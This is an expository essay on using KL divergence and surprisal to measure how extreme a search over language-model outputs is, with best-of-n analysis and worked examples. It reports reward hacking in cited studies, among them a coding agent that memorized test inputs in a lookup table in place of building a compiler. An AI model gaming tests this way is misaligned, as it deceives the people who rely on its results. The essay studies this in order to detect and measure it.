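# KL divergence of a search and surprisal of its output as measures of how extreme the search is

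## What a search does to a base distribution

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and surprisal, two quantities from information theory, can each measure how extreme a search is, meaning how far its results are from what would have turned up without searching. This is useful in artificial intelligence because a program that searches many possible plans for one that does well on a written test may find a good plan, or it may find one that scores well but does nothing useful. If harder searching makes the second outcome more likely, a measure of how hard the program searched is also a rough gauge of danger.

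### Searches, scores and exploits

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, assigns a probability to every text it could write in reply to a prompt, and each run draws one text according to those probabilities. The *base distribution*, p, is the set of probabilities with which outputs appear when no search selects among them, and p(x) is the probability of one particular output x. An output can also be a computer program, a plan of action, or the next movement of a robot arm.

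A *search procedure* takes candidates from the base distribution, computes a number called the *score* for each, and returns a candidate with a high score. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is an elaborate example. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 67 mathematical problems. A language model makes altered copies of the better programs in a pool, fixed code runs and scores each copy, and the high scorers are copied and altered in the next round. Every round involves chance, so two runs on the same problem can return different programs. A search therefore has its own distribution, the *output distribution* q, where q(x) is the probability that the whole procedure returns x. High-scoring outputs are usually more probable under q than under the base distribution p, and low-scoring outputs are usually less probable.

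The score is a proxy for what people want, and it can be wrong. An *exploit* is an output that scores well because of a flaw in the specification but doesn't do what the specification's writers wanted. The specification is whatever determines the score, such as a set of tests, a checking program or a model trained to predict human ratings. Georgiev and colleagues found exploits in their own work and describe a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was a checker that tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points, when the condition had to hold everywhere, so a function that dips below zero between the points would pass.

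*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides a blunter case from software. It gave AI coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents could see one suite of tests, which checked each feature separately, and they repeatedly revised their code to pass it. A hidden suite tested the same features in combination, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might require both in a single query. The hidden suite added no new requirements, so a program that met the existing ones would pass both suites. One agent that was supposed to build a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) instead produced a 2,900-line lookup table of memorized test inputs, which could handle those tests but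 could not compile anything else.

Most of the failures that Zhao and colleagues found were less blatant than this, with features that worked alone but broke in combination. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, so those tests barely helped to tell the cases apart. On tasks whose reference solution was longer than 25,000 lines, the largest gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was 100 percentage points, which means a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as *reward hacking*, the field's usual name for exploiting a score. Some of it is surely incompetence, because weaker models had larger gaps. It still counts as an exploit, because the definition depends on the high score and the failure behind it, not on the agent's motive.

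### Best-of-n

AlphaEvolve is too complicated to analyze exactly. The standard simple search is *best-of-n*, which draws n independent samples from the base distribution, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 1 this is ordinary sampling. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, points out that best-of-n changes only how one samples from the model, not the model itself. Lambert adds that related techniques are often used in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing on each query.

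A search changes the output distribution without changing the model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an example in which a model has two outputs, 0 and 1, each with probability 1/2, and output 1 has the higher score. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n samples are 0, which happens with probability 2^-n. That probability is 1/4 with two samples and about 1/1000 with ten.

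A larger n might bring more exploits because scores contain errors. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus some error. Picking the top score favours candidates with large positive errors as well as those of high quality, and the largest error tends to grow with the number of candidates. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, treat reward hacking as a known weakness of the method for this sort of reason, since the search can exploit the scoring model's errors. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that control robots, where the winning action was increasingly one whose score was too high as n rose.

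This does not always happen. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) covers agents that work through a task in many steps, with a selector model choosing among several candidates at a step. A judge reviewed all 2,300 successful attempts and labelled 17 as reward hacking, and no best-of-n setting differed significantly from the baseline without selection. These results do not contradict those for the robots, because the scores were different and had different flaws, but they do mean that n alone is a poor guide to risk. Only best-of-n has this number, and AlphaEvolve has no exact equivalent. A measure of extremity that applies to any search has to come from p and q.

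### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

The *surprisal* of an output is minus the logarithm of its probability under the base distribution:

surprisal of x = −log₂ p(x)

Rare outputs have high surprisal, and a certain output has a surprisal of zero. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in *bits*, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Stone (2018), in *Information Theory*, illustrates the unit with a traveller who does not know the way. Choosing the right road at a fork with two equally likely roads takes one bit. Three such forks in a row lead to eight possible destinations, so picking out one takes three bits. The logarithm is used so that surprisals add where probabilities multiply.

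Stone uses the example of a bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The surprisal of heads is −log₂ 0.9, about 0.15 bits, and the surprisal of tails is −log₂ 0.1, about 3.32 bits.

*Entropy* is the average surprisal of a distribution's outputs under that same distribution:

H(p) = Σ p(x) × (−log₂ p(x))

where the sum runs over all outputs. For the bent coin it is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.469 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. Weissman (2016), in *EE 376A*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, stresses that entropy belongs to the distribution as a whole and not to any one outcome, in the way that a mean does. It is zero when one outcome is certain. For m possible outcomes it is largest when all are equally likely, and then it equals log₂ m.

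Surprisal and entropy each involve a single distribution. KL divergence compares two. For a single output x, the *log-ratio* is log₂ (q(x) / p(x)), which is positive if the search made x more likely than it was under the base and negative if the search made it less likely. The KL divergence of q from p is the average log-ratio over outputs that the search returns:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) × log₂ (q(x) / p(x))

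The two-output model of Beirami and colleagues makes a convenient example, with n = 2:

| Output | Base probability p | Search probability q | Log-ratio in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −1.000 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.585 |

The average under q is 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 0.585 = 0.189 bits. With ten samples it is 0.989 bits. It approaches 1 bit as n grows but never exceeds it, because the search can at most return output 1 every time.

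KL divergence is never negative, although the individual log-ratios it averages can be, as the one for output 0 is. Weissman derives this from the concavity of the logarithm and also shows that KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The divergence is infinite if the search can return something the base would never produce. This cannot happen with best-of-n, because it only returns samples from the base.

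Swapping p and q in the table changes the KL divergence from 0.189 bits to 0.208, so it is not strictly a distance, though Lambert notes that people in the field call it one anyway. The order above, with q first, is the useful one for judging a search because it averages over what the search returns. Most training methods also use this order. According to Lambert, the most popular way in 2026 to keep a model from changing too much during training on human feedback is to penalize its KL divergence from the starting model.

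Much of the machine-learning literature, including the paper by Beirami and colleagues, uses logarithms to base e (about 2.718) instead of base 2, so the unit is the *nat* instead of the bit. An output with probability 1/e, roughly 37%, has a surprisal of one nat. One nat is about 1.44 bits and one bit is about 0.693 nats, so the 0.189 bits in the coin-like example are 0.131 nats. Changing the unit multiplies every surprisal, entropy and divergence by the same factor, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

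### A million plans, sixteen of them exploits

To compare the two measures, suppose the base distribution covers 2^20 (1,048,576) equally likely plans, and no two have the same score. Sixteen of the plans are exploits, and they have the sixteen highest scores. The best plan that does what people wanted ranks seventeenth.

Each plan has probability 2^-20, so its surprisal is 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. Stone pictures this as twenty forks in the road. The entropy of the base distribution is also 20 bits, because entropy is the average surprisal and every plan has the same surprisal. A plan picked at random is an exploit with probability 16/2^20, which is 2^-16, or one in 65,536.

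Taking a single random plan is very unlikely to produce an exploit, while ranking all the plans and taking the top one is certain to. Best-of-n falls in between. Because the exploits outscore everything else, best-of-n returns one exactly when at least one of its n samples is an exploit. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − 2^-16)^n, which is about 1.5% for a thousand samples.

The example is simpler than real cases, where language models spread their probability very unevenly over texts and a flawed test may well rank some honest solutions above some exploits. It is useful because we can calculate every probability in it exactly, including the one that matters, the chance that the search returns an exploit.

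Suppose, as is usual, that nobody can recognize an exploit on sight and discard it. Before the search runs, a person who knows the procedure can in principle compute its KL divergence from the base, which covers every plan the search might return, weighted by its probability. After the search runs, the one plan it returned has a surprisal under the base. The two figures are equal if the search always returns the same plan, but otherwise they can differ. (A third measure, optimization power, depends on how often a random plan would score at least as well as the returned one.) Anyone deciding whether to carry out the plan wants to know which figure, the KL divergence of the procedure or the surprisal of the plan, indicates how likely the plan is to be an exploit.

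## KL divergence as a property of the whole procedure

A search has a single KL divergence from its base, even if every run returns a different plan. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this divergence to measure "how much optimization we have done".

### Drawing until something passes

The easiest search to analyze draws from the base until a sample scores above a fixed threshold, then returns that sample. Let E be the set of outputs that pass, and p(E) their total probability under the base. The search never returns anything outside E. Inside E the outputs keep their relative proportions, scaled up so that they add to one:

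q(x) = p(x) / p(E) for every x in E

The log-ratio is then −log p(E), whichever x comes back, and so is its average, the KL divergence:

KL(q‖p) = −log p(E)

The right-hand side is the surprisal of the event that a base sample passes the threshold. The surprisal of the returned output is usually larger. If the top 1,024 of the million equally likely plans pass the threshold, p(E) is 2^-10 and the KL divergence is 10 bits, while every plan the search can return has a surprisal of 20 bits. The other 10 bits come from which of the 1,024 passing plans the search happens to return, which the score does not influence.

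Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, studied this kind of search for models that must obey a hard rule, such as including a given phrase. Of all the distributions that always obey the rule, the base restricted to E has the smallest KL divergence from the base. Others can be much further away. A search that always returned the single best plan would pass the threshold every time too, and its KL divergence is 20 bits. A short proof in Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, explains the difference. If q returns only outputs in E, and p_E is the base restricted to E, then

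KL(q‖p) = −log p(E) + KL(q‖p_E)

The last term is never negative, so −log p(E) is a lower bound. For the search that always returns the best plan, both terms are 10 bits.

The threshold search needs 1/p(E) draws on average, or 1,024 in the example, which is 2 to the power of its KL divergence in bits. Beirami and colleagues found that if the search stops at draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) equals the KL divergence in nats on average (the sum is zero if the first draw passes). So someone can estimate the divergence by averaging this sum over several runs, without knowing the base probability of any output.

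### The formula for best-of-n

Best-of-n has no fixed threshold, because the score an output needs to be selected depends on the other samples. Beirami and colleagues handle this by laying all the outputs end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, lowest score on the left, and giving each a stretch as wide as its base probability. A uniformly random point lands in an output's stretch with that output's probability, so picking a point this way is the same as sampling from the base. Best-of-n picks n points and returns the output under the rightmost one.

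All n points lie to the left of a position t with probability t^n. An output whose stretch runs from a to b therefore has

q(x) = b^n − a^n

In the two-output model from earlier, output 1 occupies the stretch from 1/2 to 1, so its probability is 1 − 2^-n, as before.

Now suppose the outputs are so numerous, and each so improbable, that every stretch is a sliver. For a sliver at position u, the ratio of q to p is the slope of t^n at that point, n·u^(n−1). The log-ratio is

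log n + (n − 1) log u

To get the KL divergence, average this over where the rightmost point falls. Its density is n·u^(n−1), and integrating by parts shows that the average of log u under that density is −1/n. Hence

KL(q‖p) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The log n term is the log-ratio of the top output, which best-of-n makes n times as likely as it was under the base. The rightmost of n points usually falls a little short of the end of the interval, which reduces the average log-ratio by nearly one nat.

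For n = 128 the formula gives 4.85 − 0.99, or 3.86 nats. For n = 1,024 it gives 5.93 nats, or 8.56 bits. Taking eight times as many samples adds only about two nats, so best-of-n needs a great many samples to get far from the base. In the settings OpenAI studied, reinforcement learning (training the model itself to score well) typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

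The number of samples determines the divergence only for this way of choosing among them. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a variant that picks one of the n candidates at random, with odds that favour high scores and a temperature that controls how strongly. At one extreme of temperature, the variant ignores the scores and its KL divergence is zero regardless of n, while at the other it is ordinary best-of-n. At any fixed temperature, the variant's output distribution approaches a limit as n grows, and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that the distribution for finite n is always closer to the base than that limit is.

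### Where the formula is too high

For several years researchers treated the best-of-n formula as exact. For example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used it to compute all their best-of-n divergences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. OpenAI's post did attach the condition that no single output has positive probability. A language model never strictly meets this condition, because every text it can write has positive probability.

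Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound. The derivation above used the log-ratio at a point, which rises from left to right within one output's stretch. But the search returns the same output wherever in the stretch the point lands, so the divergence depends only on the average ratio over each stretch, and this averaging cannot increase it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same bound from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that applying the same operation to samples from two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Mroueh's proof also covers scores with ties, which the original proof excluded.

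The two-output model shows how large the error can get:

| n | Formula, in nats | True KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.131 |
| 10 | 1.403 | 0.685 |
| 128 | 3.860 | 0.693 |
| 1,024 | 5.932 | 0.693 |

The formula grows without limit, but the true value levels off at log 2 (0.693 nats), the KL divergence of restricting the base to an event of probability 1/2.

If no output has a base probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is accurate when n²δ is small. For the million plans, this bound is about 0.03 nats at n = 128. At n = 1,024 the bound is about 2 nats, but the actual error is less than a thousandth of a nat, so the formula can be accurate even when n²δ is not small. When Beirami and colleagues computed exact values for equally likely outputs, the formula stayed close to them as long as n was well below the number of outputs.

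For a real language model, the formula's accuracy depends on the prompt. A long answer can be written in so many ways that any exact wording is very improbable, and the formula is then accurate enough. But when Beirami and colleagues asked a version of Google's Gemma model "What is the capital of France?", the formula was far off by the time n reached 20.

The formula can also overestimate the KL divergence when the distribution is lopsided. In one of their constructed examples, the best of five outputs has probability 1/10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. With a hundred samples, the search nearly always returns the second-best output, and the true KL divergence is about 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. More samples make little difference until n reaches the thousands, when the search starts finding the best output and the divergence climbs again. The formula's value rises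 smoothly with n throughout.

### The cost in base samples

For the threshold search, the exponential of the KL divergence was exactly the average number of draws. A similar result holds more widely for importance sampling, which estimates averages under q using base samples from p, weighting each sample x by q(x)/p(x). In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that roughly exp(KL) samples are both necessary and sufficient, with the divergence in nats, provided that the log-ratio of an output drawn from q is usually close to its average. Imitating a search with a KL divergence of 10 nats would then take about 22,000 base samples.

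The theorem's estimate of the required number of samples is very rough. If the log-ratio typically fluctuates by s around its average, the number lies between exp(KL − s) and exp(KL + s), up to a constant multiplying s. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples counts successes in repeated independent trials, and coin tosses are a simple case. If the base is 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 100 tosses of the bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.531 bits per toss, or 53 bits in all, which suggests about 10^16 samples. The log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 9.5 bits, so that figure could be off by a factor of several hundred either way. Beh and colleagues later replaced the average with an exact condition on the log-ratio itself. Loosely, the number of samples n has to be much larger than the ratio q(x)/p(x) for nearly every x that the target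 produces.

Estimating an average under q is also a different task from producing one output that looks as if it came from q, and a search is closer to the second task. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, asked how many base samples one needs to be able to select one whose distribution gives every event a probability within ε of its probability under q. If one knows only the KL divergence, about exp(KL/ε) samples are enough, and some distributions require nearly that many. For an exact match, the number depends on the *max-divergence*, the largest log-ratio over all outputs. Flamich and Wells (2024), in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation*, cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, the average number of samples examined must be at least the exponential of the max-divergence.

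These figures can be far apart, as they are for best-of-1,024. The exponential of its KL divergence is 377, while the worst-case figure exp(KL/ε), with ε = 0.1, is about e^59. The search uses 1,024 samples, which equals the exponential of its max-divergence, log n. So exp(KL) is a reasonable guide for best-of-n, off by a factor of about e, because no log-ratio is far above the average. It can be useless for a search with a few enormous log-ratios.

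### What the average leaves out

If a search returns an ordinary base sample in 99 runs out of 100, and one particular text with a surprisal of 200 nats in the remaining run, its KL divergence is 1.94 nats, about the same as best-of-18. The exponential of this divergence is 7, but sampling from the base would take around e^195 samples to have even half the search's chance of producing that text. The log-ratio is 195 nats for the run that returns the text and very slightly negative for the others, while the KL divergence is the same whichever kind of run occurs.

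The log-ratio varies much less under best-of-n, but it still differs between runs. With n = 1,024 it can't exceed 6.93 nats, and in about one run in twenty it falls below 3.94. Published figures are often averaged a second time, over prompts, so a single number can combine prompts where the search changed almost nothing with prompts where it changed a lot.

KL divergence also doesn't show whether a change helps raise the score. Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare different methods of optimization. They point out that some changes to a model raise the divergence without raising any score, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization.

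The KL divergence also doesn't depend on whether the score is right, because the best-of-n formula contains n and nothing about the score. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) had to introduce a separate quantity for the proxy's error to study how much true quality a search loses by relying on a proxy.

In the million-plan example, the score can change without changing the KL divergence. When the sixteen exploits have the highest scores, best-of-1,024 returns one of them in about 1.6% of runs. If someone fixes the specification so that the exploits get the sixteen lowest scores, the search returns an exploit only if all 1,024 samples are exploits, which will never happen in practice. The KL divergence of the search is 5.93 nats in both cases.

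## Surprisal as a property of the returned output

Anyone with access to the base model can compute the surprisal of a returned plan without knowing how the search worked. A short identity connects this surprisal to the KL divergence of the search. For any output x,

−log p(x) = log (q(x) / p(x)) − log q(x)

because the q(x) terms cancel. The left side is the surprisal of x under the base. Averaging both sides over the outputs that the search returns gives

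average surprisal = KL(q‖p) + H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of the output distribution. The KL divergence is there because the search favours some outputs over others. The entropy is there because the search still leaves something to chance.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that language-model training relies on the same identity. Training adjusts a model to lower the average surprisal of a fixed collection of texts. Since the entropy of that collection doesn't depend on the model, lowering the average surprisal is the same as lowering the KL divergence of the texts from the model.

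In the million-plan example every plan has a surprisal of 20 bits, so a harder search can only move bits from one term to the other:

| Search | KL divergence, in bits | Entropy of q, in bits | Average surprisal, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random plan | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Best-of-128 | 5.57 | 14.43 | 20 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 8.56 | 11.44 | 20 |

Someone who saw only the surprisal of the returned plan could not tell these three searches apart.

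### Why ordinary samples have high surprisal

With plain sampling, q equals p, the KL divergence is zero, and the average surprisal is the entropy of the base. For language models that entropy can be large. A model writes a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the tokens' surprisals add. If tokens average 1 nat each, a 200-token text has a surprisal of about 200 nats, or a probability of around 10^-87. The text is this improbable without any selection, because the model had to write some text and all but a few texts of that length were about as improbable or more so.

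One nat per token is a plausible round figure. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the entropy of models' own samples and expressed it as a branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same entropy. One nat per token is a branching factor of e, or about 2.7. At the start of a reply, the measured branching factor was as high as 12 (2.5 nats) for base models, which here means models without the extra training that turns them into assistants, and as low as 1.2 (0.18 nats) for models with that training. Over 200 tokens, those rates would add up to about 500 nats and 36 nats. Neither kind of model keeps its starting rate, because the branching factor usually falls as a text goes on, but the surprisals of two models' answers to the same question can differ by hundreds of nats without any search.

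For a single model, the surprisal of a long sample is quite predictable, because the fluctuations in each token's surprisal mostly cancel over many tokens. Nearly all long samples belong to what information theorists call the *typical set*, the outputs whose surprisal per token is close to the entropy per token. The textbook proof assumes that the symbols are independent of each other, which the words of a text aren't. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a version without that assumption. For a long sampled text, the surprisal per token is almost certain to be close to the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions along that text.

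In tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, two openly available models, the surprisal of each model's own samples stayed within two standard deviations of the predicted value. For Llama, a *Harper's Magazine* article and a text by ChatGPT were both several standard deviations above the predicted value. A surprisal well above the entropy therefore suggests that a text isn't an ordinary sample from the base, but not that a search produced it, since a human journalist wrote the *Harper's* article.

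### The most likely output

When high surprisal is normal, very low surprisal is unusual. For 100 tosses of the bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the entropy is 46.9 bits, and the surprisal of a random run usually falls within about 10 bits of that. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, which has a surprisal of only 15.2 bits and turns up about once in 38,000 tries. Any particular sequence with ten tails is 3.5 billion times less likely than all heads, but there are 17 trillion such sequences. Aboulalaâ uses this coin to explain why random sampling from a language model almost never produces the model's most probable text.

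For a while it wasn't clear how strange the most probable text could be, because finding it means searching an astronomically large space. Machine-translation programs at the time normally used beam search, which extends a few of the most probable partial translations one token at a time and can miss the most probable complete one. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) noticed that adding a token never raises a translation's probability, so a program can safely abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than a complete one it has found. With this shortcut they found the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences.

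The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Exact search, which returns the most probable translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation, while beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3. With a larger model, the most probable translation was empty for 25.8% of the sentences. With the first model, it was empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. When Stahlberg and Byrne required a translation to be at least a quarter as long as the original, the lengths of the results clustered just above that minimum.

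Suppose a good 30-token translation has an average surprisal of half a nat per token, or 15 nats in total, so that its probability is about 3 in 10 million. If an empty translation has a probability of one in a million, it is more probable than the good one, although the model would almost never produce it when sampling. Good translations are far more probable in total, but that probability is spread over a great many wordings.

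That result is dated, and current models are much better. The more useful question today is whether, among several ordinary answers, the more probable ones tend to be better. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested this with open models of up to about 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks, including mathematics, medicine and programming. Across different questions in the same benchmark, more probable answers were more often correct, most clearly in mathematics. This may be partly because the models wrote more predictable answers to easier questions.

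But a search chooses among answers to the same question, and among those the relationship between probability and correctness mostly disappeared. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each question and correlated probability with correctness within each set. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, and only one benchmark, a set of mathematics problems, had a positive average. Changing the sampling settings to get more probable text did not reliably raise accuracy either. Weighting a vote among the answers toward the more probable ones often did worse than counting every answer equally.

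Very improbable answers may be an exception. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports a test in which a program accepted an answer as correct if its probability exceeded a cutoff. Raising the cutoff from a very low value made the program more accurate at first, because extremely improbable answers were mostly wrong. Further increases stopped helping and then reduced accuracy, as the program began to reject many correct answers. I would expect both findings if surprisal identifies garbled text but is otherwise nearly uninformative.

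### 128 replies to one question

In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) asked a version of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, to name famous actors who started their careers on Broadway, and sampled 128 replies. The "KL-divergence" they report for each reply is the divergence of a procedure that always returns that reply, which is the reply's surprisal. It ranged from 627 to 5,870, with a mean of 1,854 and a standard deviation of 1,039.

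Best-of-128 would return one of these 128 replies, so the surprisal of its output would be at least 627 nats, while the KL divergence of the search is at most 3.86 nats. The surprisals of the replies also differ by thousands of nats, although all the replies came from plain sampling.

The exact figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Its experiments limited replies to 256 tokens, and at that length the mean is over 7 nats per token, equivalent to choosing among some 1,400 equally likely tokens at every step, which is very high for a model's own samples. The maximum looks impossible under the same settings, which allowed only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. With Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, any token that passes this filter has a surprisal below 12.7 nats, so the total for 256 tokens cannot exceed about 3,250 nats. Perhaps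 Jinnai and colleagues used other settings for this prompt, or their sum included something besides the reply. The comparison with KL divergence doesn't depend on the exact figures, because even at 1 nat per token, the surprisal of a 256-token reply would be 66 times the largest KL divergence that best-of-128 can have.

Jinnai and colleagues tested whether a reply's probability indicates how unusual the reply is. They sampled 128 replies to each of 1,000 instructions, converted every reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its distance from the centre of the replies to the same instruction. The correlation between this distance and the log-probability was about 0.08, so improbable replies were no more likely than probable ones to be unusual in content. A reply's average similarity to the other replies correlated much more strongly with the distance, between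 −0.56 and −0.85, but both measures were computed from the same lists of numbers, which favours a strong correlation. When they used surprisal as a penalty in best-of-n, the gains were only marginal.

### Improbable is not the same as selected

Suppose a forecast gives each of ten days an independent, even chance of rain. Any particular sequence of rainy and sunny days then has a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is a surprisal of 10 bits. Ten coins lying on a table, all heads up, also have a surprisal of 10 bits under fair tossing, but most people would conclude that somebody had arranged them.

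The two cases differ in their alternative explanations. People who arrange coins often choose all heads. If they do so half the time, all heads is 512 times as probable with an arranger as without one, a log-ratio of 9 bits. Even if someone arranges the coins on only one table in a hundred, an arranger is about five times as likely as chance once we see all heads. For the weather, no familiar process favours that sequence over the other 1,023, so the log-ratio is about zero.

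If someone could control the rain and wanted to keep voters in certain districts at home on certain days, they might choose exactly the same ten days of weather. The surprisal would still be 10 bits, but the log-ratio could now be as high as 10 bits too. The sequence alone is therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart.

A search can also make its output *less* surprising. One method that Zenn and Geiping tested draws up to 32 samples and keeps the one with the highest probability under the model. This is best-of-n with probability as the score, and with 32 samples its KL divergence can reach 2.5 nats. But its output has lower surprisal, on average, than an ordinary sample, so a monitor that looked for high surprisal would rate this search as safer than no search at all.

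### Length and wording

Much of a text's surprisal comes from things that have little to do with what it proposes, most obviously its length. A 2,000-token plan has roughly ten times the surprisal of a 200-token one, even if the extra tokens are filler. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple length penalty performed as well as or better than more elaborate penalties.

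Dividing surprisal by the number of tokens removes the effect of length but not of other factors, such as memorization. Mudireddy and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the opening of an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* and measured the surprisal of the rest. It was below 0.11 bits per token, because the model had memorized the book. At that rate, a thousand tokens of the book have less total surprisal than a 200-token reply at 1 nat per token.

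An output's surprisal also depends on its wording. Jinnai and colleagues point out that "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." count as completely different outputs. If a model can phrase a plan in a million equally likely ways, each phrasing has 13.8 nats more surprisal than the event that the model proposes the plan in any wording. That event's surprisal is hard to calculate because nobody can list all the phrasings of a real plan.

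Linguists face a similar problem when they use probability to test whether a model knows grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, note that a good model should assign a higher probability to "He went to the store" than to "Cordelia went to the store", because people write about Cordelias less often. In one of their examples, GPT-2 assigned a higher surprisal to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because texts seldom mention more than one moon. To correct for this, they compare pairs of sentences that carry the same message and differ only in the error, so that the probability of the message largely cancels.

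### The log-ratio

The log-ratio gives a similar cancellation for searches because, by the identity above, it equals an output's surprisal under the base minus its surprisal under the search.

Suppose a search changes how often each plan appears but not how each plan is worded. Let p(m) and q(m) be the probabilities of the plan m without and with the search, and let r(x) be the probability of the wording x given the plan. Then p(x) = p(m) r(x) and q(x) = q(m) r(x), so the log-ratio of the text is log (q(m) / p(m)), whatever the wording. Filler that the search doesn't influence cancels in the same way. Real scores often depend on wording and length, and then the log-ratio includes that influence, as it should, because the search selected for it.

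KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio, so the log-ratio is its natural counterpart for a single output. With best-of-1,024 on the million plans, the top plan has a log-ratio of 10 bits and the plan ranked 1,025th has one of 8.56 bits, although both have a surprisal of 20 bits.

The drawback of the log-ratio is that it requires q. When the search consists of training a model, q is easy to get, because the trained model and the starting model both assign a probability to any text. Direct preference optimization, a common way to train models on human choices, uses these log-ratios in its objective. As Jinnai and colleagues write it, the objective rewards a model for giving the preferred response a higher log-ratio than the rejected one. For best-of-n, the formula from the interval construction gives q if we know where the output's score ranks among base samples. For a system like AlphaEvolve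 there is no formula, and estimating q(x) by repetition would mean running the entire search until it returned the same program several times, which might never happen for a long program. Computing that program's surprisal under the base model takes only a single pass through the text.

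## Deterministic search, where the two measures coincide

A search that returns the same output x on every run has q(x) = 1, and every other output has probability zero. Its KL divergence is then an average over a single case:

KL(q‖p) = 1 × log (1 / p(x)) = −log p(x)

The KL divergence of a deterministic search that outputs x equals the surprisal of x. This is because average surprisal is the sum of KL divergence and the search's entropy, which is zero for a deterministic search. Any other search has positive entropy, so its KL divergence is lower than the average surprisal of its outputs.

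Learning theorists use this special case in *PAC-Bayes bounds*, which limit how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. The bound loosens as the KL divergence grows between the training algorithm's output distribution and a prior distribution fixed before anyone sees the data. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), a tutorial, shows that with M candidate models of equal prior probability, an algorithm that settles on one model has a KL divergence of log M, whichever model it is. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) applies this to picking one of M saved versions of a language model. With unequal prior probabilities, the divergence depends on the choice, and *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) gives it as the logarithm of one over the chosen model's prior probability.

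For the million equally likely plans, the result is 20 bits for every deterministic search, good or bad.

### When the divergence is infinite

If p(x) = 0, then −log p(x) is infinite. A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, but the settings people use for sampling often give some texts zero probability. For example, the filter that Jinnai and colleagues used excludes the least probable tokens at each step. If the base includes such a filter, a text with even one excluded token has probability zero, and a search that always returns that text has an infinite KL divergence.

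Continuous outputs cause the same problem. Suppose the output is the angle of a robot's arm and the base spreads angles evenly over a full turn. The probability of any exact angle is zero, so a search that always returns one exact angle has infinite KL divergence. Rounding makes the divergence finite but arbitrary. It is 10 bits if the controller stores the angle with 10 binary digits and 30 bits with 30 digits, though the movement is practically the same. The divergence of best-of-1,024 barely changes, from about 8.5 bits with 10 digits to 8.56 with 30, provided that no two angles have the same score.

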